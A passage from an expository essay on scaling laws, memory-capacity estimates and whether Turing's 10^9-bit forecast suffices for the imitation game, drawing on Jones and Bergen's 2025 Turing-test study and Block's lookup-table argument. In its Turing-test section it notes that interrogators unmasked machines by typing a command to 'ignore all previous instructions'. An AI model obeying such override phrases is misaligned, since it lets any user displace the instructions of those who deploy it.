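| *E* | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A*, α | 406.4, 0.34 | 482.0, 0.348 |
| *B*, β | 410.7, 0.28 | 2,085.4, 0.366 |
| Loss with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| The same text, unlimited parameters | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| The same parameters, unlimited text | 1.77 | 1.90 |

By the corrected fit, parameters and data each account for about half of Chinchilla's avoidable loss, whereas the original fit attributed two thirds of it to data. Relative to more text, more storage would have helped a little more than the 2022 constants suggest, but even unlimited storage would have left the loss well above the floor. The floor itself is uncertain, since the two estimates of it differ by 0.13, more than unlimited parameters would reduce the loss under either fit.

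The best ratio of training tokens to parameters can also differ from 20 to 1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives how the best ratio changes with compute and shows that it stays constant only if α and β are equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer to train a smaller model for longer, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

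Even the form of the equation can be improved. Hoffmann and colleagues added the loss from too few parameters to the loss from too little data, while in the 2020 formula for both together, the effect of each depended on the other. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. In one set of tests, the hybrid had about a third of the 2022 formula's error when predicting the loss of models larger than the ones used to fit it. All these formulas describe particular training methods, so on their own they can't show how much of AI's progress came from scale and how much from better methods.

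### Why the loss might follow a power law

The traditional explanation starts from the fact that language has a few very common patterns and an enormous number of rare ones. Suppose that a network learns the most common patterns first and has room for *m* of them. Its error then depends on how often the other patterns occur. If the pattern ranked *i* occurs in proportion to 1/*i*^1.5, the patterns left over have a total frequency roughly proportional to 1/*m*^0.5, so the network needs four times the room to halve its error. This account would have suited Turing, because it attributes the improvement to a bigger store holding more. It also implies that the exponent depends on how quickly the patterns get rarer.

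Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, proposed a cause that depends much less on the data. A network represents each feature, such as a word or concept, as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions equals the width of its layers, usually a few thousand at most. A space with *m* dimensions has room for only *m* directions at right angles to one another, but a model may have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as more abstract concepts. The network therefore uses directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition, and each active feature slightly disturbs the others. The average squared overlap is about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the disturbance.

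Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a small network trained to compress a long list of features into fewer dimensions (its width, *m*) and then restore the list. They used a training setting to control how much the features overlapped. When the network represented only the common features, without overlap, its error followed a power law only if the frequencies of the features did. When it represented all the features, with overlap, its error fell roughly as 1/*m* for a wide range of frequencies. In four families of real language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the part of the loss due to width fell as 1/*m*^0.91, close to the prediction. But the small network has no layers for processing language, and Liu and colleagues did not work out its behaviour rigorously or study what happens as the data grows.

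If they are right, a network's size helps partly because of how the network arranges the information it holds, which is what Shannon meant by logical organization. Training produces that arrangement, so no engineer has to design it.

Liu and Gore (2026), two members of the same group, later proposed a fuller theory in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They argued that the loss has one part inversely proportional to a network's width, another to its depth, and a third to the cube root of the training time. The number of parameters is about 12 × width² × depth, so doubling both width and depth halves the first two parts but takes eight times the parameters. If compute is divided well between network size and training time, the avoidable loss should fall in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so halving it takes 2^6, or 64, times as much compute. They proposed that these exponents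 are the same for all current language models, and that better data or designs change only the coefficients. They acknowledged that this needs more testing.

An analysis of language itself suggests the opposite. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, reasoned that a model can use a distant word as a clue only once it has enough text to distinguish a real connection from chance. Connections weaken with distance, so a model with more data can use words further back, which makes the next word easier to predict. They measured how fast connections weaken and how much each extra word of context helps, and from these two measurements alone predicted how the loss would fall as data increased. The predicted exponents were 0.185 for a collection of simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Small models trained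 on each collection agreed with the predictions.

Those exponents differ from each other and from Liu and Gore's one third. The theories may apply to different situations, since Cagnetta and colleagues made data the only limit, while Liu and Gore considered models that see new text at every step. Cagnetta and colleagues also tested their theory only over distances of a few tens of tokens, and current models take in far longer texts. One result they cite does not fit the traditional explanation. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports power laws in networks trained on random walks, data with no obvious power law of its own. Without an agreed explanation, anyone who extends a curve far beyond the models already trained has to assume that the pattern will continue.

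### Lower loss, but which abilities?

All of these theories are about average loss, which may barely change when a model learns a new skill. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and that a model without it splits its probability evenly between two candidates. Mastering the skill lowers the average loss by 0.69 / 1,000, or about 0.0007, which is too little to notice on a graph. Branwen gave the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Any reader sees the mistake, but always getting such pronouns right, instead of guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character.

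Kaplan and colleagues made the same point about their own curves, comparing them to the growth of an economy, which is smooth overall and doesn't show which technologies are behind it. Chinchilla, for example, beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. Liu and colleagues suggest that two models with the same loss could differ in how well they reason, depending on how they store their features.

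People who tried to predict abilities directly did not do well either. In 2021, a group of 73 experienced forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 per cent. Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. Branwen calculated that 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would lower its loss from 1.73 to about 1.24, but he wrote "I don't know" about what such a model would be able to do, and he knew of nobody who did. His estimate that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss also seems to compare bits with nats. In the same unit, the loss fell by only about a quarter, so the new ability that impressed him so much had come with a fairly modest change in loss.

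### Can anyone prove the hypothesis wrong?

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin based an objection on this uncertainty. They separated the claim that loss falls as a power law of compute from the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls. The first claim is falsifiable, because a curve that flattened out early would refute it. But they found it uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss only for what it might imply about abilities. They argued that the second claim is unfalsifiable, because its supporters do not say which abilities will appear or when, so no result could count against it.

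They had two further complaints. One was about how researchers score models. A 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues showed that apparent leaps in ability can result from the choice of score. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right half the time, the whole answer will be right about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent per digit, that rises to 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent to 77. Steady progress on single digits therefore looks like a sudden jump in arithmetic ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the jumps mostly disappeared.

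The other complaint was that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. Psychologists trust an intelligence test partly because people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cited evidence that language models' scores lack this pattern, so an IQ of 150 may mean nothing for a model.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that surprise is not essential to it. The general claim is that models with lower loss become more able across a wide range of tasks, which anyone can test by choosing the tasks in advance. Hoffmann and colleagues came close to this when they predicted from their curves that a smaller model with more data would beat Gopher, then tested that model, Chinchilla, on more than a hundred tasks. If Chinchilla had lost on most of them, the result would have cast doubt on the link between loss and ability. OpenAI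 went further with GPT-4. Before the training run had finished, it used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves recommend registering predictions in advance and using a variety of scores.

The reply works for claims about named tests, where failure is possible and visible, but not for the vaguer claim that a large enough model will eventually become generally intelligent. That claim has no deadline, and its supporters can answer any failure by asking for a bigger model.

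### Turing's child machine, with a library

This programme resembles Turing's child machine in its simple initial design, large store and use of teaching. Like Turing, Sutton and Branwen rely mostly on learning and very little on hand-written knowledge. A language model starts with random parameters and a design that makes up very little of the finished system, much like the nearly blank notebook Turing imagined.

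Turing's machine had a human teacher, whose rewards and punishments could convey at most one bit each, whereas a language model learns by predicting each token of text that people wrote for other readers. The vocabulary that Kaplan and colleagues used has 50,257 tokens, so revealing the next one can convey nearly 16 bits to a model that considers them all equally likely. This solves Turing's problem of filling the store without sixty programmers, but only as long as there is enough text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion on about 216 trillion.

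Turing had no measurements of how performance improves with storage or teaching. Today's developers can train a series of small models, fit a curve and estimate the loss of a large one before paying to train it. But the curve does not show how low the loss must be for a model to play the imitation game well, so a forecast like Turing's also needs evidence from actual conversations.

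## How much storage does human-like conversation need?

Turing's figure of 10^9 bits was mostly guesswork. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since measured human memory in several ways, and in 2025 two language models competed successfully with people in the imitation game, in nearly the form he described. The memory experiments suggest his figure was about right, but the one model whose size is public takes up thousands of times more storage than he estimated.

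### What a brain holds

Published estimates of human memory run from about 10^9 bits to more than 10^20, mostly because they count different things. The largest is von Neumann's, from the 1950s. He supposed that each of 10^10 nerve cells takes in about 14 distinct impressions a second, each worth one bit, and that the brain never truly erases any of them. Sixty years is about 2 × 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime's impressions come to:

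14 bits a second × 10^10 cells × 2 × 10^9 seconds = 2.8 × 10^20 bits

Von Neumann's total counts the signals passing through nerve cells and treats each cell's signals as separate information, although a single sight or sound activates many cells at once. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, thought the total almost certainly too large. But its assumption that nothing is forgotten is still in dispute, and *Graceful forgetting* (2025) describes memory researchers as divided over whether the brain keeps every sensory input. To hold von Neumann's total, each of the brain's roughly 10^14 synapses would have to store 2.8 million bits, but the brain may also store information elsewhere, for instance in RNA. *Graceful forgetting* adds that a brain that kept everything would still have to find the right memory among all the others, which Shannon would have considered a problem of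 logical organization.

Most modern estimates start from the synapses. A synapse's size is a good guide to its strength, so the number of distinguishable sizes determines how many bits it can store. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated that number by comparing pairs of synapses where one nerve fibre connects twice to the same branch of another cell. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference between them shows how loosely the brain controls synapse size. The team reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, about six thousandths of a millimetre across, from electron microscope images. They found ten such pairs and added seven from other animals. Sizes within a pair typically varied by about 8 per cent, while the largest synapses in the block were sixty times the size of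 the smallest. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit in that range, which gives log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits per synapse.

Seventeen pairs is a small sample, but later work gives similar numbers. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) counted 24 sizes by a newer method and put the capacity between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. The higher figure is what 24 equally common sizes would give. Synapses in other parts of the brain seem less precise. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only five sizes, or 2 bits, in a neighbouring region of the hippocampus, and *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits across several mammals. At 2 to 5 bits each, 10^14 synapses could hold 2 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 bits, so Moravec's guess of one byte per synapse was not far off. Conversation may need less than this total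 capacity, because much of the brain handles vision and movement, and much of what it holds may be duplicated.

In 1986 Thomas Landauer tried to measure how much people remember. Merkle says Landauer treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared what went in with what came out. In the experiments he analysed, people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, which can detect even a vague memory. Often people who had never seen the material took the same test, and the gap between the two groups' scores showed how much came from memory rather than guessing.

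Shannon's measure turns such scores into bits. A true-or-false answer carries no information if it is right half the time, about half a bit if it is right 90 per cent of the time, and a whole bit if it is always right. Landauer divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got about two bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person awake sixteen hours a day takes about 24 years to accumulate 10^9 bits. Merkle puts the lifetime total at somewhat more than 10^9 bits and thinks this estimate is accurate only to within a factor of ten.

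Landauer had machines in mind as well as people. Merkle quotes him asking, "How much would a robot need to know to match a person?" But his estimate leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and anything people are born with. Landauer (1988) stated this limitation in his title, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. A machine also has to store the equivalent of the inborn part, which Turing hoped would be small.

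Knowing a language takes up surprisingly little of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an adult English speaker has learned, assuming a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. The sounds of the words take about 400,000 bits, at 10 bits a word. Word frequencies take another 80,000, and grammar only about 700. Nearly all the rest is meaning. They modeled each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space and assumed that learning a word narrows down its location by one bit in each dimension, which gives 12 million bits.

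Mollica and Piantadosi's total is 12.5 million bits, or about 1,900 for every day of an eighteen-year childhood. Most of that is for meaning, which is also the least certain estimate. For their minimum estimate of meaning, they imagined a child born with all 40,000 concepts who has to learn only which word goes with each, which would take about 554,000 bits. Their upper estimate for the whole language is 41 million bits, only a twenty-fifth of Turing's figure.

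| Estimate | Bits | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 2.8 × 10^20 | Every nerve impulse of a lifetime |
| Synapse counts | 2 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^14 | Distinguishable states of the brain's connections |
| Landauer | About 10^9 | What people can later show that they remember |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | 1.25 × 10^7 | Knowledge of English |

Landauer's figure is the most relevant to the imitation game, because an interrogator can test only what a player can recall. Its agreement with Turing's is partly luck, since Turing had no such experiments and used a different method. Merkle found the figure encouraging for computer builders, and wrote that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than people already had in 1988, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". A small estimate of human memory can therefore favour Shannon's side of the question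 as easily as Turing's, because if people need only 10^9 bits, capacity was no longer the main thing missing by 1988.

### What fits in 125 megabytes

A store of 10^9 bits is 125 megabytes. It can hold a neural network of about 62 million parameters at sixteen bits each, or 250 million at four bits each. The text of the conversation and the software that runs the network also need room, so the real limit is slightly lower. At sixteen bits per parameter, GPT-3 would need 2,800 times as much storage.

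A network does not fill all this space with knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much it does store by training models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Because a computer had picked the details at random, Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. Each person had one of 67,200 birth dates, 200 birthplaces, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers:

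log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits per person

The text also gave the city where each person worked, but this added no information because it followed from the employer. Allen-Zhu and Li then used each model's accuracy to work out how many bits it must have stored. After training on each fact about 1,000 times, a model stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever its size or shape. It could use this knowledge to answer questions such as when somebody was born.

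Models stored only 1 bit per parameter for facts they had seen just 100 times, half as much as for facts they had seen more often. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for these rarer facts fell twentyfold. Putting a marker, such as the name of a reliable website, in front of the useful passages reduced the loss to a factor of two, because the models learned which sources were worth remembering. A model's capacity therefore depends on how its training data is presented as well as on its size.

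Allen-Zhu and Li also compressed trained models to see how many bits each parameter really needs. At eight bits the models lost nothing. At four bits, they kept only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Applied to Turing's store, their results give:

| Bits used for each parameter | Parameters in 10^9 bits | Knowledge stored |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 62.5 million | 125 million bits |
| 8 | 125 million | 250 million bits |
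| 4 | 250 million | 175 million bits |

Eight bits is the best of the three, but a network still uses only a quarter of the store for facts. The four-bit result comes from a single compression method applied after training, and a better method might improve it. At these rates, a network would need about 4 × 10^9 bits to store as much as Landauer estimated an adult remembers, which is four times what Turing allowed. The 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated for knowledge of English would fit within Turing's allowance many times over.

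In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by measuring memorization alone. They trained networks on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a network can only memorize them. A random string of 1,000 bits normally takes 1,000 bits to write down. If somebody with access to the network can describe it in 100, the network must be holding the other 900. Morris and colleagues gave networks more and more of these strings until the amount held stopped rising at the network's capacity. Doubling the storage for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the average capacity by less than a tenth, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

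They also trained networks on ordinary text. Each network at first memorized its examples. Once the text contained more information than the network could hold, it began to lose details of particular passages and learn patterns that applied to many. This fits Branwen's argument that a network with too little space to memorize has to learn the general rule. Limited storage may therefore be of some help to a machine with only 10^9 bits, provided the rules themselves fit.

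Some recent networks separate storage from computation. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameters are divided into groups, and each token passes through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 groups that used less than 9 per cent of their parameters at a time, and found that they stored only about a quarter less information than ordinary networks. The parameters not in use at a given moment still hold information, like the bits on the Manchester computer's magnetic tracks.

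Text can be stored more compactly than in a network. The Hutter Prize is a competition to compress the first billion characters of a copy of Wikipedia, with the size of the program that unpacks them counted towards the total. By 2024 the best entry had reduced the text to about a ninth of its size, or 9 × 10^8 bits, which would just fit in Turing's store. That is several times as much text as the half of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* that the store could have held uncompressed. But a machine would have to unpack the text before looking anything up, and the unpacked text needs eight times the whole store.

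### Five-minute conversations

Gonçalves (2024) argues in *Passed the Turing Test* that Turing never meant anyone to run the imitation game with real players. Turing kept changing the rules, and Gonçalves reads the game as a thought experiment meant to unsettle people who were sure that machines could not think. That may be right about Turing's motives, but his forecast for the game included a date, a score and a storage capacity, and he wrote that the only really satisfactory support for it would be to do the experiment. The forecast is specific enough to check, whatever his reasons for making it.

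Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, came close to Turing's design. For up to five minutes, each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, then had to say which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They played 1,023 usable games, with a median of eight messages over about four minutes.

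Earlier tests had mostly used an easier version, with one conversation at a time and no person to compare the machine with. In one of these tests, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time. When other researchers ran the three-player game with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and LLaMA-3.1-405B from Meta. They added ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot with simple hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. All three language models received basic instructions and some background, such as recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA were also told to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

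| Machine | Interrogators who took it for the person | Interrogators who were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 79% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. LLaMA's result was close to chance overall, though it did much better with the Prolific players (65 per cent) than with the students (45 per cent). Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, and by that standard both passed.

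Turing's forecast set a lower threshold, since a machine would meet it by fooling 30 per cent of interrogators. GPT-4.5 and LLaMA did so overall even without the persona, though both fell just short among the students. ELIZA came close, fooling 27 per cent of the Prolific players. One interrogator picked ELIZA as the human because the real person in the other window had been so hostile. Since a few pages of rules from the 1960s can nearly reach this threshold, it is a weak test of intelligence and would also be a weak test of how much storage intelligence needs.

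The persona made the biggest difference in the experiment, doubling GPT-4.5's success rate without adding any parameters. GPT-4o, without a persona, did slightly worse than ELIZA despite having far more storage. A model's size limits what it can do in the game, but its performance also depends on whether someone has told it how to behave.

At sixteen bits per parameter, LLaMA-3.1-405B takes up about 6.5 × 10^12 bits, some 6,500 times Turing's figure. Even at four bits per parameter, it would take up about 1,600 times his figure. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.5. The LLaMA result shows that 6.5 × 10^12 bits is enough to play the game well, but it doesn't establish the minimum. Jones and Bergen chose their two main models because those models did best among seven in a trial run, and were not looking for the smallest that could pass.

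### Would a small model be caught?

There is a theoretical way to connect the length of the game with the size of the machine. Yuxi Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains a method that Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu had proposed the year before. It imagines a perfect judge who reads a text one token at a time and asks how much likelier a person would have been than the machine to write each one. On average, every token shifts the logarithm of the odds by the machine's avoidable loss, which is its loss *L* minus the floor *E*. To be ten times surer of one answer than the other, the judge needs to read about

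ln 10 / (*L* − *E*) tokens

With an avoidable loss of 0.1 nats, that is 23 tokens. Halving the avoidable loss doubles the number of tokens, so a longer game requires a better model and, other things equal, a bigger one.

Real interrogators are slower than a perfect judge. Liu estimated the difference using "Human or Not?", an online game from early 2023 in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a human or a machine. They were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and each side wrote roughly 30 to 50 tokens. If the machines were about as good as GPT-4, a perfect judge would have needed only a fourteenth to a fifth as many tokens to be equally sure.

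The same reasoning can be applied to Turing's store. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time has odds of 7 to 3, and the natural logarithm of that is 0.85. By Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the scaling formula, a network with 125 million parameters and unlimited training text has an avoidable loss of:

482 / (1.25 × 10^8)^0.348 ≈ 0.73 nats per token

A perfect judge would need 0.85 / 0.73, or about 1.2, tokens to reach Turing's threshold. A human judge would need between 6 and 16, or about a sentence. By the same calculation, a machine that has to write 100 tokens in five minutes without being identified would need between 23 billion and 450 billion parameters. At eight bits per parameter, that is roughly 200 to 3,600 times Turing's figure.

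LLaMA's 405 billion parameters fall inside that range, but the theory does not easily explain the rest of Jones and Bergen's results. A perfect judge can never do worse than chance, yet interrogators who questioned GPT-4.5 with its persona chose wrongly almost three times out of four. They relied on an idea of how machines talk, which GPT-4.5 did not fit, rather than comparing probabilities. The scaling formula also describes how well a network predicts text of every kind, from legal documents to computer code, whereas a player in the imitation game has to sound like only one person. A small network trained just for that could have a much lower loss on its own conversations than the formula predicts.

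The interrogators' topics should also help a small model. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about jobs or daily life, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. When interrogators explained whom they judged to be human, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing mistake. Those who judged a player human because it did not know something tended to be right, since the large models showed too much knowledge. A model with 10^9 bits would be less likely to have this problem because it could store less.

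The interrogators' most effective strategies were to say something bizarre or to type a command, such as one to ignore all previous instructions. Few interrogators tried either, but an expert would use them all the time, and a machine needs more than a stock of small talk to see through them. Turing specified an average interrogator. A longer game with experts would need a better machine, which could take far more storage than this experiment suggests. As an extreme case, Liu treated the review of a scientific paper as a very long imitation game. By the 2022 scaling formula, training a model to pass it would have cost about 200 years of the world's economic output.

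### Getting more from each parameter

All these size figures depend on when the network was trained, because newer models do more with the same number of parameters. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tried to measure how fast this happens. It defines a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test results, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. A model with 2 billion parameters that matches a reference model with 4 billion has a density of 2. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) summarizes the earlier paper's finding that the best density among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months.

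If that held for conversation, Turing's figure of 10^9 bits would soon be enough. LLaMA-3.1-405B, released in July 2024, would have to shrink about 6,500-fold to fit, which takes nearly 13 doublings. Even at a slightly slower pace of one doubling every 3.5 months, a model of 10^9 bits would match LLaMA-3.1-405B by early 2028.

There are good reasons to doubt that date. Density is a relative measure based on standard tests, and *Densing Law of LLMs* concedes that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability. The trend may also be slower than a doubling every 3.5 months. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That tenfold saving in three years means density doubled about every eleven months, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would have produced a saving of more than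 a thousandfold. At the slower rate, a model equal to LLaMA would not fit in 10^9 bits until about the end of 2035.

Li's main objection is that the law applies to only part of what a model does. Skills such as reasoning or following instructions can be compressed, because a better method may do the same job in less space. But an isolated fact, such as that a particular student competition began in 2014, can't be compressed, because it can't be inferred from anything else the model has stored. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits, however good the network is.

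To test this, Li wrote 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure, and gave them to open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size. Across 100 models with known release dates, newer ones scored hardly any higher than older ones of the same size. The improvement was about a tenth of what the densing law predicts, and too small to distinguish from zero. In mixture-of-experts models, scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number in use at any one time.

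This fits both Turing's view and Shannon's. How many facts a machine can hold depends on its storage, much as Turing's way of counting suggests. Skill in using those facts depends heavily on how the network is built and trained, and a better design can make up for a smaller store. Human-like conversation needs both facts and skill, but five minutes of small talk needs few obscure facts. At Allen-Zhu and Li's rates, Turing's store of 10^9 bits could hold 250 million bits of facts, enough for the founding years of more than 25 million institutions if the names took no room. No interrogator would expect a person to know a thousandth of that. The limit that Li found is therefore unlikely to stop a model of that size from playing the imitation game. It is harder to say how little storage the skills need.

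### An experiment at Turing's size

The direct way to find out is to repeat Jones and Bergen's experiment with a model that takes up 10^9 bits, including its software. About 120 million parameters at eight bits each would fit. The smallest model in Li's study had 135 million, so networks of nearly the right size already exist, and they run without special equipment. A fair test would require training the model specifically for this kind of conversation. Larger models could help by producing practice conversations for it to learn from. Turing's rules would allow this because his size limit applied to the machine being tested, not to anything used to train it.

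The same experiment should include models of several sizes between 10^9 and 10^13 bits, all with the same persona, to show where the success rate starts to fall. It should also include ELIZA, as a check on the interrogators and to show how well a very small program can do. Jones and Bergen had 254 games for GPT-4.5 with its persona. With that many games for each model, a success rate of 30 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to distinguish a model well above Turing's threshold from one well below it.

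If the small model fooled 40 per cent of interrogators, Turing's figure would have been large enough, and his forecast would have been wrong only about the date. If it failed, that would show that 10^9 bits is too little for the training methods of the day, but a better method might later succeed with the same storage. Turing saw this difficulty. Gonçalves quotes him calling the gap between machine and brain "largely a quantitative matter", but also worrying that people might have enough capacity and "just won't find an appropriate programme". Ruling out his figure for good would require showing that no program of that size could succeed, which no number of failed models can do.

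## Could stored answers take the place of thinking?

With unlimited storage, a machine could play the imitation game with hardly any program. It would store every conversation that could arise, with a suitable reply at each point, and look up what to type next. Shannon and John McCarthy described such a lookup-table machine in 1956 as an objection to Turing's test, because it would give suitable replies without thinking. The machine relies almost entirely on storage, so it fits the strong version of the storage-capacity view as closely as any machine could.

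### Shannon's dictionary and Block's aunt

In the preface to *Automata Studies*, a collection of papers they edited, Shannon and McCarthy took Turing to define thinking as the ability to answer questions well enough to deceive a human questioner for a reasonable time. They saw an advantage in a definition that depends only on observable behaviour, but objected that someone could in principle give a machine "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli". The machine would look up each reply in a "dictionary", under an entry for the whole conversation so far, because the right answer to "Why?" depends on what came before it. It would meet the definition without doing what people ordinarily call thinking. McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that they wanted a definition to take account of "the manner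 in which the machine arrives at its responses".

Shannon had already imagined a table replacing a speaker of English. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he asked people to guess a passage one letter at a time and recorded only the letters they got wrong. Someone who always made the same guesses, such as a perfectly identical twin, could restore the whole passage from that record. Shannon suggested replacing the twin with a complete list of the original person's guesses, one for every possible sequence of *N* letters.

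The philosopher Ned Block described the conversational version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He starts with every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. Programmers pick out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. In a more economical version, the programmers store a branching tree, with a branch for everything the interrogator might say and a single reply to each.

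Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that conversation. Block compared the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies that somebody else thought up. But the person at the other end of a radio has to hear the question, while Block's programmers finish their work before the interrogator begins. The machine therefore has a real capacity to answer sensibly, and testing that capacity alone cannot distinguish it from something that thinks.

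If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, Block wrote, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own, just as people's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it. The objection that a program merely displays its programmers' intelligence would therefore not apply to Turing's child machine. He said that his own machine lacked the "richness" of information processing needed for intelligence, though he wished he could say more about what that richness was.

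### The size of the table

Shannon's guessing experiments give a way to estimate how many conversations the table must hold. With 26 letters and a space, a completely random text carries about 4.75 bits per character. English carries much less because readers can often predict it. In one test, a person who had seen the previous 100 letters guessed the next one correctly at the first attempt 80 times out of 100. Shannon put the information in ordinary literary English at roughly one bit per letter. On average, then, each further letter doubles the number of likely texts, and an exchange of 500 characters has about

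2^500 ≈ 3 × 10^150

likely versions. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

The tree version needs fewer entries, because only the interrogator's remarks create new branches. If the interrogator writes half of the 500 characters, the table needs about 2^250 (2 × 10^75) entries, or one for every 55,000 or so atoms in the observable universe. If the interrogator writes all 500, the number goes back up to 10^150.

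These figures cover only likely remarks, but an interrogator can also type unlikely ones. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, saying something bizarre was one of the most effective ways to identify a machine. McDermott allowed for this by counting almost everything an interrogator could type in one turn of up to 500 characters, using the 10,000 most common English words, a few invented words and some punctuation. He got about 3 × 10^367 possibilities. Fifty such turns in an hour would give more than 10^18,000 conversations.

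Block discussed a much lower estimate, based on the psychologist George Miller's figure of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences. Shannon's rate of about five bits per word gives nearly the same number, 2^100 likely sequences of twenty words. Block assumed, quite arbitrarily, that 10^15 of Miller's sentences make sense. If an hour-long conversation contains a hundred of them, there are still 10^1,500 possible conversations.

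The 10^9 bits of storage that Turing forecast could not hold even a short table of this kind. At one bit per entry, they would cover only what an interrogator was likely to type in the first 30 characters, or about six words. A machine that met his forecast in full would have to produce most of its replies some other way.

### A definition or a practical test?

Block was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies. A single logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition, whether or not anyone could build it, so he did not think the size of the store of answers mattered.

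In his introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, Copeland replies that Turing was not defining thinking. Turing called success in the game a "criterion" for thinking, and in a 1952 radio discussion he said he did not want to define it. He also accepted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose the game, which would make no sense if thinking meant winning. A definition has to hold in every possible world. If "bachelor" means an unmarried man, no possible world contains a married bachelor. A practical test only has to work in the actual world, where nobody can store the table or search it in time.

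Copeland finds a hint of how Turing might have answered in the same radio discussion. Max Newman, the mathematician who had brought him to Manchester, said it would take only an hour or two to write a program that played perfect chess by examining every variation, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years for a move. Turing replied that time was "the one question which will involve all the real technical difficulty". They were talking about search, so this is only indirect evidence of what he thought about stored replies. The lookup table has a similar weakness, though, because it is easy to describe but would need an impossible amount of storage.

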